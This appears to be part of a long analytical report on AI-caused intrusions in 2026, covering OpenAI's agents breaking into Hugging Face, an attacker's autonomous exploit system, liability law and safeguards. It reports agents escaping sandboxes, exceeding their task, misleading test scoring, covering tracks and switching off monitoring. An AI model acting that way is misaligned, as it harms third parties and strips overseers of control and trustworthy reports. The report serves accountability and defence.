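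Even a strong pattern in a collection of records may come from how people gathered them. In the part of Kumar and colleagues' registry where a generative AI system itself acted, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involve actual harm, compared with 8% for systems that need a person's approval. This difference is not proof that approval works, because the approval group consists almost entirely of disclosed flaws and research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, and includes only one attack and one accident.

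The registry is more useful for identifying what safety tests omit. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, covers only failures that an attacker triggers, so an agent could pass every case and still delete its owner's database while trying to fix something else.

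## What separates an attack from an accident?

An attack differs from an accident mainly in what the people responsible intended, which is rarely clear from the break-in alone. Researchers who classify harm from AI also start with intent, but they mean different things by it.

### Three ways to classify harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the already common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious. In an accident, an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended. They objected that both categories concern only the last step before the harm, so they added a third, structural risk, which comes from the conditions in which people make decisions, such as competition. In many situations, they argued, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk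 about the same, so it may be more useful to ask what created the dangerous conditions than what triggered the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The system that turned patches into attacks, exploit_agent, clearly falls under malicious use. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not want, would probably count as a malfunction, although that is an odd word for agents competent enough to find unknown flaws and divide the work among themselves.

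The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from earlier classifications, classifies harm by whether a human or an AI caused it and whether it was intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal. Under this scheme, exploit_agent's attacks were intentional harm by humans. OpenAI's agents expected to get into Hugging Face and planned how to do it, so their break-in could count as intentional harm by an AI, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted it. Another scheme could classify the same break-in as a malfunction.

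None of these schemes has a separate category for recklessness or negligence. In the comments on the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligent events between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that "accident" can already imply blame when a company releases a product. For example, people call the 737 MAX crashes "accidents" and still blame Boeing. He is right about ordinary speech, but a category that includes both bad luck and ignored warnings is too broad for deciding what a company should have done differently.

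### exploit_agent and the OpenAI incident compared

| Question | exploit_agent | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the harm? | Whoever built and ran it | Nobody at OpenAI, on the available evidence |
| Who chose the target? | Probably a person | The agents |
| Did the operator hide? | Yes | No, but its first account left out important warnings |
| Did the operator stop it and help the victim? | Not as far as anyone knows | Yes, but only after the break-in was over |
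| How could investigators trace it? | Through a server that the operator left exposed | Mainly through OpenAI's own records |
| Would it happen again? | Yes, by design | OpenAI did not want it to, but its agents had escaped more than once |
| Who could have prevented it? | Mostly the victims, by patching | Mostly OpenAI |

There is good evidence in both cases about whether anyone intended the harm. exploit_agent's server held stolen data and, as Riley reported, scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. A researcher who had lost control of an experiment would have little use for those. OpenAI wanted its models to write exploits, but only inside the test. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes the incident as harm without malicious intent. In July, that conclusion relied on OpenAI's word, but Hugging Face's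 chief executive has since accepted it, and the break-in brought OpenAI no benefit.

An AI can choose the target in a deliberate attack as well as in an accident, so that choice does not clearly separate the two. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, describes the Chinese-speaking attacker whose campaign Unit 42 uncovered. The attacker sent the agent one instruction and left. When its first targets looked unpromising, the agent compared ten families of software products and picked a new target. The attacker did not choose that target but had set the agent to attack strangers, whereas OpenAI had not given its agents such a task.

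Openness suggests innocent intent but doesn't prove it. OpenAI came forward promptly, though its first account was incomplete, while exploit_agent's operator has not come forward. Other careless operators may say nothing. Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, an analysis for law firms, points out that the OpenAI incident became public because the victim found it first. Nobody knows how many other models have crossed a boundary that their developers believed was closed.

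An operator who means no harm can help a victim only after noticing what its system has done. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face, stopped the tests, locked away the research model and delayed some of its training runs. These steps helped the investigation but could not limit the break-in, which had ended a week earlier.

Investigators traced both systems partly by luck. They found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Unit 42 got an unusually complete view of the other attacker because the AI agent accidentally published its working files. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was responsible, according to Cameron. It suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but only OpenAI had the records to confirm this quickly.

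The exploit_agent system is meant to repeat its work, going through one patch after another. OpenAI did not want its agents to leave the sandbox again, although its first repair failed to keep them in. Both operators have reason to study a failure, the attacker to make the next system harder to catch and OpenAI to keep its agents in the sandbox.

exploit_agent's victims could have protected themselves by patching sooner. The companies whose commercial models it used could perhaps have closed its accounts, but it could also run models on the attackers' own hardware. Several parties could have helped to prevent the OpenAI incident. Cameron lists three organisations that controlled part of the boundary: OpenAI, the maker of the software that the agents exploited, and Hugging Face. The responsibility is not equal, however, because only OpenAI had seen its agents getting out and could have stopped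 them.

### The same intrusion from the victim's side

The table mostly describes people. The AI systems' behaviour would be a much worse guide to whether an incident was an attack. Concealment can even be misleading, because a model can hide what it does when its operator has no wish to hide. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, wrote that OpenAI's models covered their tracks. He gave no details, but the outside investigators also found that agents had tried to mislead the test's scoring. Attackers' autonomous systems, by contrast, have tended to be easy to notice.

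Careful behaviour proves little either. The agents in Hugging Face's network only simulated destructive commands, but a spy trying to stay unnoticed would also avoid breaking things. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, Hugging Face reported that the intruder's software seemed to come from a security research tool. This was a good clue, but criminals use such tools too, as the attacks with PentAGI and CAIRN show.

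An invented example shows how much a victim can learn from such clues. Suppose one AI intrusion in 50 is an accident, and intruders ignore customer records and take the answers to a test ten times as often in accidents as in attacks. If a victim sees this behavior, the odds of an accident rise from 1:49 to 10:49, which raises the probability from 2% to about 17%. The clue is useful, but an attack is still much more likely, and the victim would be right to call the police.

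### Is the distinction useless?

The distinction between an attack and an accident may seem useless to defenders if a victim cannot tell which one occurred. Tenable, a security company, groups seven incidents together, some involving AI systems used for attacks and others involving AI systems that escaped containment. This grouping makes sense for its customers because an unpatched server is vulnerable to both.

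Whether a company has to notify its clients, its insurer or the authorities can depend on who broke in and why, but it may have to decide before it knows. In Cameron's account, Hugging Face believed for roughly five days that it was under criminal attack, and learned the truth only after it had decided to rebuild machines and contact the police.

People can also lie about intent. Mishcon de Reya warns that a bad actor could claim to have broken into a system only to defend against attacks. A criminal could also claim that a test had gone wrong, and an outsider would need the operator's records to check.

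These are good reasons for a victim to begin with the same response in every case. The case for ignoring the distinction afterwards is weaker, because whether the incident was an attack or an accident still affects prevention, the later response and blame.

Different measures prevent the two kinds of harm. The threat of arrest might deter exploit_agent's operator, but OpenAI was not planning a break-in, so a threat would not have prevented one. OpenAI needed a better sandbox and someone to stop the test when the sandbox failed. Those measures would not stop exploit_agent, because its operator wants it to reach other people's machines.

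The distinction also affects what a victim should expect next. A company robbed by criminals may face a ransom demand or find its data for sale. Hugging Face could instead work with OpenAI to establish what the agents had done, which removed much of the uncertainty. Its data still wasn't safe, because one agent had already copied private material into a public dataset.

Blame depends most directly on intent. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the incident, and Mancini reports that he accuses the company of disregarding public safety and not being transparent with the public. Neither accusation depends on OpenAI having intended the break-in. A case against exploit_agent's operator would more naturally concern the break-ins themselves. Cameron and Mishcon de Reya expect that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the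 harm. Foreseeability matters much less when an attacker planned the harm.

### When malware goes further than its author wanted

In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, attackers hid a worm called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread through the internal networks of international companies and badly disrupted the shipping company Maersk, among others. It even reached Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

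If Ukraine was the target, as both governments concluded, the attackers were at fault in different ways towards different victims. They intended to harm Ukrainian organisations. They may not have wanted to hit Maersk, and they almost certainly did not want to hit Rosneft. But anyone who releases a worm knows that it spreads, so the damage elsewhere was at least reckless and should not be called an accident.

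AI could make it more common for attacks to hit unintended targets. NotPetya's developers wrote its instructions themselves and still could not confine the damage. Someone who releases a system that chooses its own steps knows even less about where it will go. The agents in the PaperCut campaign breached 20 servers in countries that their operator had told them to avoid. The operator was still an attacker, rather than merely careless, because the agents were meant to breach strangers' servers elsewhere.

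### When the operator knows the risk

An operator can run a dangerous system without being careless. Guan and colleagues deliberately released a worm in their laboratory, but they kept their barriers outside its reach and watched those barriers continuously. Whether an operator is careless depends on whether the precautions match the danger and, when they do not, on what the operator knows.

OpenAI's case is difficult because the knowledge was spread across the company. Some staff had seen the agents get round the network's limits, but by OpenAI's account the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the problem. OpenAI also discloses in its technical report an earlier sign of danger to Hugging Face, the eventual victim. On 26 May, agents on an unrelated task used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July break-in, and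 the report does not make clear whether anyone noticed at the time.

Recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June come closest to that, but they may have thought that only OpenAI's own systems were in danger. The leaders look more negligent than reckless, if they really did not know. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for containing no reasoning by its employees. This is a serious gap, because their reasons would help to show whether the fault was recklessness or negligence. OpenAI concedes only that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

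The same conduct can become worse as the operator learns more. Anthropic found that Claude had entered real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs. If the company repeated those runs unchanged, it could expect about six more. The first six happened because nobody had checked the internet connection. Anthropic would now know what to expect, so it would be accepting the next six as a consequence of testing. It still would not want them to happen, but the people whose systems Claude entered would have little reason to care about that.

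### When the model takes a step nobody requested

Cameron recounts a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos Preview. Testers put an early version in a sandbox and told it to try to escape. It did, and emailed the researcher to report its success. It had also gained access to the open internet and posted on public channels, neither of which was part of the task, so a single label for the whole run would be misleading.

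A practical test is whether the operator would have stopped the step if they had been watching. The attacker in Unit 42's case would presumably have welcomed the agent's new target, so choosing it was part of the attack. Anthropic's testers would probably have stopped the public posts, so those were more likely an accident.

The test is less clear for OpenAI. The company would surely have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, but in June its staff watched the agents misbehave and let them continue. What they saw was less serious than a break-in at another company. Still, an operator who repeatedly sees and allows unwanted steps becomes more responsible for the next one, even without asking for it.

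OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true of each action, but people chose the training, the tasks and the sandbox. The MIT repository's category of intentional harm by an AI helps describe what the agents did, but it should not be used to assign blame, because a person can be at fault for harm that an AI planned.

### Pressure to hurry

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example of structural pressure is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering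 cutting the project.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which restarted its tests two days after taking the compromised service offline. According to Cameron, the company has acknowledged that its new controls slow down its research, so there was a trade-off between speed and containment. But no public evidence shows that haste to release a model caused the restart. The incidents at Anthropic give some support to a structural explanation, because one engineer's error at OpenAI would not explain the connection that Anthropic and Irregular left open. The two competing laboratories were both testing dangerous abilities with reduced safeguards, and both overlooked break-ins.

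Pressure helps explain careless decisions but does not fully excuse them. Shah notes that the word "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That does not fit either case well, because Uber's engineers could have left the brake on and OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run in June.

Structural pressure can also lead to deliberate attacks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that if AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks first, even when their motives are defensive. Such a break-in would be intentional, with a chosen target and a hidden operator. But replacing the official who ordered it might not prevent the next one, because the successor would face the same rivals and the same pressure to act first.

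## How does the law treat intent and carelessness?

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet to show how poor its security was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's decision in his appeal, he wanted the worm to spread widely but use little computing time, so that nobody would notice it. He underestimated how often it would reach machines that already had a copy. The extra copies made computers crash or freeze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed them until it was too late. The estimated cost at each site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

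A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage, not only that he meant to get into the computers.

The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law put the word "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but when Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, it put "intentionally" before the access alone. According to a Senate report on the changes, Congress wanted to punish deliberate intrusion and not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, but he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had none, so he was guilty even though he never wanted them to crash.

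The decision is useful against an intruder whose program does more damage than planned, but much less useful against someone who never meant to enter another person's computer.

### Three damage offences

Congress has since amended the law several times. The current text, section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, has three damage offences in subsection (a)(5).

| Offence | Mental state for the access | Mental state for the damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
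|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | None stated, but the person must knowingly cause the sending | Intent | 10 years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise 1 year; more for serious injury or death |
| (B) Unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
| (C) Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intent | None | 1 year |

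The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, interference with medical care, a threat to public safety, and damage to ten or more computers. Morris's offence was closest to what is now (C).

"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, so copying a file may not count. "Loss" is broader and includes a victim's reasonable costs of investigating and repairing its systems. If data is stolen, prosecutors can use subsection (a)(2), which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, even if they cause no damage.

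### An attacker who launches an AI system

Suppose a criminal starts a system like exploit_agent, and it breaks into a company and locks its files. The criminal knowingly caused the system to send its commands, which satisfies the first part of (A). Locking the files made them unavailable, as the criminal intended, which satisfies the second. Under the text, it doesn't matter that a model wrote the commands.

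If the criminal wanted only to copy data and the system crashed a server by mistake, (A) no longer applies. Because the access was still intentional, (B) applies if the criminal was aware of a serious risk of damage, and (C) applies if not. The copying itself falls under (a)(2).

Morris did not pick each of his victims, and the court did not require it, which weakens any defence that the AI picked the victim. The same reasoning probably covers the 20 servers that the PaperCut attacker's agents breached in countries they were supposed to avoid, because the attacker meant the agents to enter strangers' servers without permission. The CFAA also covers attempts, and it applies to computers abroad if their use affects US commerce. The main difficulty in prosecuting such attackers is identifying and arresting them.

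### A laboratory whose test escapes

The same steps give a different result for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Offence (A) doesn't apply because it requires intentional damage, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any. Offences (B) and (C) and subsection (a)(2) don't apply because they require intentional unauthorised access, and OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack software inside a sandbox, not another company's servers.

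*AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), nevertheless outlines a possible case under the recklessness standard in (B). A prosecutor could argue that a company disregards a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately turns off the safeguards and leaves a route to the internet. The argument has become stronger since the alert was published on 3 August, because OpenAI later disclosed that in June its staff had seen agents getting around the network's limits.

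But the recklessness in (B) concerns the damage. A prosecutor would first have to prove that somebody intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorisation, and evidence of recklessness would not prove that.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite, *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), do not solve this problem. In *Bowen*, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage to a vehicle. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant its update to enter the car, though neither intended the damage. If the Toronto researchers' AI worm had escaped from their laboratory, it could have spread just as Morris's did, but they had meant it to enter only their own machines.

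Courts have rarely dealt with defendants who deny intending the access at all. In a 2003 article, the law professor Orin Kerr observed that disputes about mental states under unauthorised-access laws had arisen only where the law also required damage and the defendant denied intending to cause it. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), an appeals court again rejected the defence that the damage was unintended.

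A prosecutor might try to treat the agents' intentions as OpenAI's. Some of the agents understood that they were attacking a real company without permission, and a company can commit a crime through people who act for it. However, Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. In a related case, an appeals court found on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a CFAA claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. The ruling did not settle how to measure intent, and those agents were acting for human users, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out.

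Another argument for intent would rely on what the staff knew, because criminal law sometimes treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain to follow. For example, an engineer who watched an agent break into a hospital every night for a week and then restarted it unchanged could hardly claim that the next break-in was unintended. In June, OpenAI's staff knew much less than this engineer would.

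This test could be hard to apply to Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs. A break-in was far from certain in any one run, but if Anthropic repeated the whole series unchanged and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 99.8%. A court would have to decide whether to apply the test to a single run or to the whole series.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, and Cohen and colleagues suggest they might do so on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. This route looks narrow. The U.S. Code allows such a suit only for a violation of the section, so the victim would face the same problem with intentional access. The Code also bars CFAA suits over negligent software design and gives victims two years to sue.

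### Negligence and faulty products

A victim of carelessness has a better chance under ordinary civil law, which doesn't require proof of intent. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. The rule reduces that responsibility if the injured party was also careless.

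In a negligence case over a break-in, the victim would usually have to show that:

- the operator owed the victim a duty to take care
- the operator took less care than a reasonable one would have
- this caused the break-in
- the victim suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates

The Independent Tribune reports that lawsuits over such incidents would most likely be decided on negligence, and that foreseeability would be one of the main points in dispute. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk, because it had warnings in May and June. Anthropic had no such warnings, but it could have discovered the open connection with a simple check. Either company might reply that other laboratories tested their models in much the same way. Common practice is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but a court can still find that a whole industry was careless.

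The last condition could be harder to meet because American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. Most of Hugging Face's known costs were purely financial, such as rebuilding machines and paying investigators. If a break-in to a hospital's computers delayed a patient's treatment, the patient would have a more conventional claim.

Several parties may share the blame. Anthropic's tests involved Irregular, and Meta has attributed a similar break-in by one of its models to a mistake in Irregular's test set-up, according to the Independent Tribune. Defendants in such a case could bring claims against one another. They could also blame the victim, since Claude got into some systems by guessing weak passwords. Employees and customers whose data leaked could also sue, as could shareholders if the company's value fell.

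Product liability can be stricter, because in many US states the seller of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care. Florida is trying to apply this rule to AI in a case unrelated to the break-ins. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's complaint of 1 June includes claims of both negligence and strict liability.

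The rule fits the accidental break-ins poorly, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. It fits a programming agent that deletes a customer's database much better, though the customer would still have to show a defect. PocketOS would also have a contract with its agent's supplier, and its terms might matter more than either rule.

### Can a company blame its AI?

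Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46.

The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition narrow, and the rest of the section supports that reading because a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to discover several unknown flaws and attack a third party.

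Those two arguments are similar, and a good lawyer could often turn the first into the second. But the second depends on what the company knew and what precautions it took, so the victim can answer it with test logs and earlier warnings. Likewise, in an ordinary accident such as the one at PocketOS, the agent's supplier could blame the cloud company's overly powerful access token, but not the agent's independence.

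*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), an announcement by the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes AB 316 as a limit on civil defendants. The law does not make companies automatically liable for what their AI does, and it does not supply the intent missing from a criminal case.

### The British gap

Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, Britain's main hacking law, a person commits an offence if they make a computer do something intending to access a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind, so an attacker cannot escape liability by letting an AI choose the victim. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

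Two other sections cover damage.

| Section | What the person must know | Mental state for the harm | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: impairing a computer or access to its data | That the act is unauthorised | Intent or recklessness | 10 years |
| 3ZA: causing or risking serious damage to people, the environment, the economy or national security | That the act is unauthorised | Intent or recklessness | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |

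Mishcon de Reya argues that section 1 does not seem to fit the OpenAI incident, because nobody intended the unauthorised access. The firm sees a potential gap in the law over whether, and when, it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to computers.

Sections 3 and 3ZA mention recklessness, but they narrow the gap less than that suggests, because the person must also know at the time of the act that it is unauthorised. Under both sections, doing an act includes causing it to be done, so a person could commit the offence through an AI system. But a laboratory that believes, even carelessly, that its agent will stay in the sandbox does not have that knowledge. British law therefore resembles offence (B) in the CFAA, in that recklessness about the harm can be enough but carelessness about unauthorised access is not.

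In the United States, at least, this was partly a choice, because Congress wanted to protect people who accidentally accessed somebody else's files. That made sense when an accidental intrusion usually involved one confused person, but it makes less sense when 700 agents can break into a company over a weekend. A new offence of reckless release could fill the gap, but a badly worded one might also deter researchers who test dangerous models with proper precautions.

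British law is stricter towards suppliers. Section 3A makes it a crime to supply a program while believing that it is likely to be used for one of these offences. This could apply to someone who sells an attack system to criminals, even if the seller never breaks into a computer.

### What Executive Order 14409 changes

On 2 June 2026, before the break-ins became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

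Cohen and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order may make a prosecution more likely, but a president cannot change the mental states that Congress wrote into the CFAA, and the order covers only access that is already illegal. Under its own terms, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend that a company record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks it considered, the containment it relied on and who approved the decision. Such a record could help defend a careful company, though it could also help convict one that wrote down a serious risk and ignored it.

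The order provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it does not require developers to report accidents.

### Must a laboratory report a break-in?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that these laws may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

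All three laws define the term identically, with four categories. Three of these require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury, but an incident must meet several conditions at once:

- the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour
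- the way it happened shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Investigators have since found that agents tried to mislead the test's scoring, which makes deception easier to argue, although misleading a score is not quite the same as evading monitoring. The second condition seems to be met, because the test was about writing exploits, not escaping. The third remains doubtful, because the incident caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm.

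Anthropic's incidents fit even less well. Claude used a connection that was open by mistake, and Anthropic has not described any attempt to deceive the company. OpenAI disclosed a more likely fit in October. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

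Even a compulsory report might reveal little, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must establish deception and catastrophic risk before it has to report, although reports are meant to help others establish these things. They would require reports of serious loss of control even without harm, give agencies power to investigate, and allow more time for incidents that need no urgent response. Their proposal is sensible for test accidents. A law that applies only after 50 deaths would not have covered any of the July 2026 break-ins or the warnings before them.

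### Investigations and the California lawsuit

State officials have acted mainly through consumer-protection and investigative powers. By early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama sent a subpoena, a legal demand for information, to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated state consumer law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California issued its own subpoena in September. In November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported a subpoena from Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier. Members of a US Senate subcommittee have also sent written questions about the incident to OpenAI's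 chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The two main claims in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are that OpenAI created a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community) and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how carefully it ran its tests. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

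The state's evidence of earlier incidents could matter most. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also lists earlier cases, including ones involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. If OpenAI knew of such cases before July, it would have great difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen another.

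California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for the company, if the court counted eighty incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is widespread, but they do not show that OpenAI took enough care. The state has not yet proved its allegations, and it is uncertain whether a court will accept that a way of testing software can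 be a public nuisance.

By mid-November, there were no public reports of criminal charges over the laboratories' accidental break-ins. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue.

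## Which safeguards work against attackers, and which against carelessness?

Refusals, account checks and restricted releases mainly protect against attackers. A model that refuses to write exploits may hinder a criminal, but refusals would not have saved the PocketOS database, because nobody there asked the agent for anything harmful. Preventing careless damage requires limits on what an agent can access and someone with the authority to stop it. Fixing software flaws helps against both attackers and carelessness, but it does not stop someone from using a stolen password or restrict an agent that has too much access.

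### Refusals, filters and bans

A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit misuse by training the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. It can also use classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. Its staff can search past activity for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible.

OpenAI tested its models' refusals with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get a model to ignore its rules. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it on its own set of tests, which does not show what share of real attackers would fail. The classifiers may catch some of what the model does not refuse. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

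Some evidence shows how well these measures work together. GPT-5.5 produced no exploits on ExploitGym when its ordinary filters were on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the break-ins the company disclosed in July, but this is Anthropic's judgement, not a test result.

Bans usually come after some harm has been done, as they did with GTG-1002. They can be more effective against malware that depends on a hosted model, such as PROMPTSPY, because a ban may disable it on every infected device at once.

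All of these controls also hinder defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 requests about hacking comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 90 from attackers and about 2,000 from everyone else. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request on national security grounds.

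### Stronger models for vetted defenders

Developers can reduce this problem by checking who the defenders are and giving them a less restricted model. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, such as those in Project Glasswing. It still uses a similar arrangement, in which partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards, while the generally released Claude Fable 5 has them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

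OpenAI has admitted far more people. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reports that the company expanded access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. In June OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security programme, and later split its vetted access into two tiers, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. The table shows the rules in late November, according to OpenAI.

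| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies and governments | Businesses only, with some exceptions |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches | Authorised security assessments and controlled research on flaws |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
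| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |

OpenAI looks at an applicant's identity and intended use. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and some safeguards stay on. The customer's administrators decide which employees get access and must keep it out of any product that outsiders can use.

The evidence that restricted access keeps strong models from attackers is indirect. In the hacking cases that Anthropic described in September, no attacker used its strongest models, and GTG-50020 failed to get access to an unreleased one. This is consistent with the restrictions working, but many criminals may not need the best model. A count of approved accounts that OpenAI or Anthropic later caught carrying out attacks would be better evidence.

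Vetting also has to happen before an emergency. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme only after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems and commercial models had refused to analyse its attack logs.

### Why these controls do not reach open-weight models

Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers. People who use an open-weight model download its parameters and run them on their own or rented machines, so their requests never pass through those servers. Before publishing the model, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. After publication, the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, close their accounts or take the copies back.

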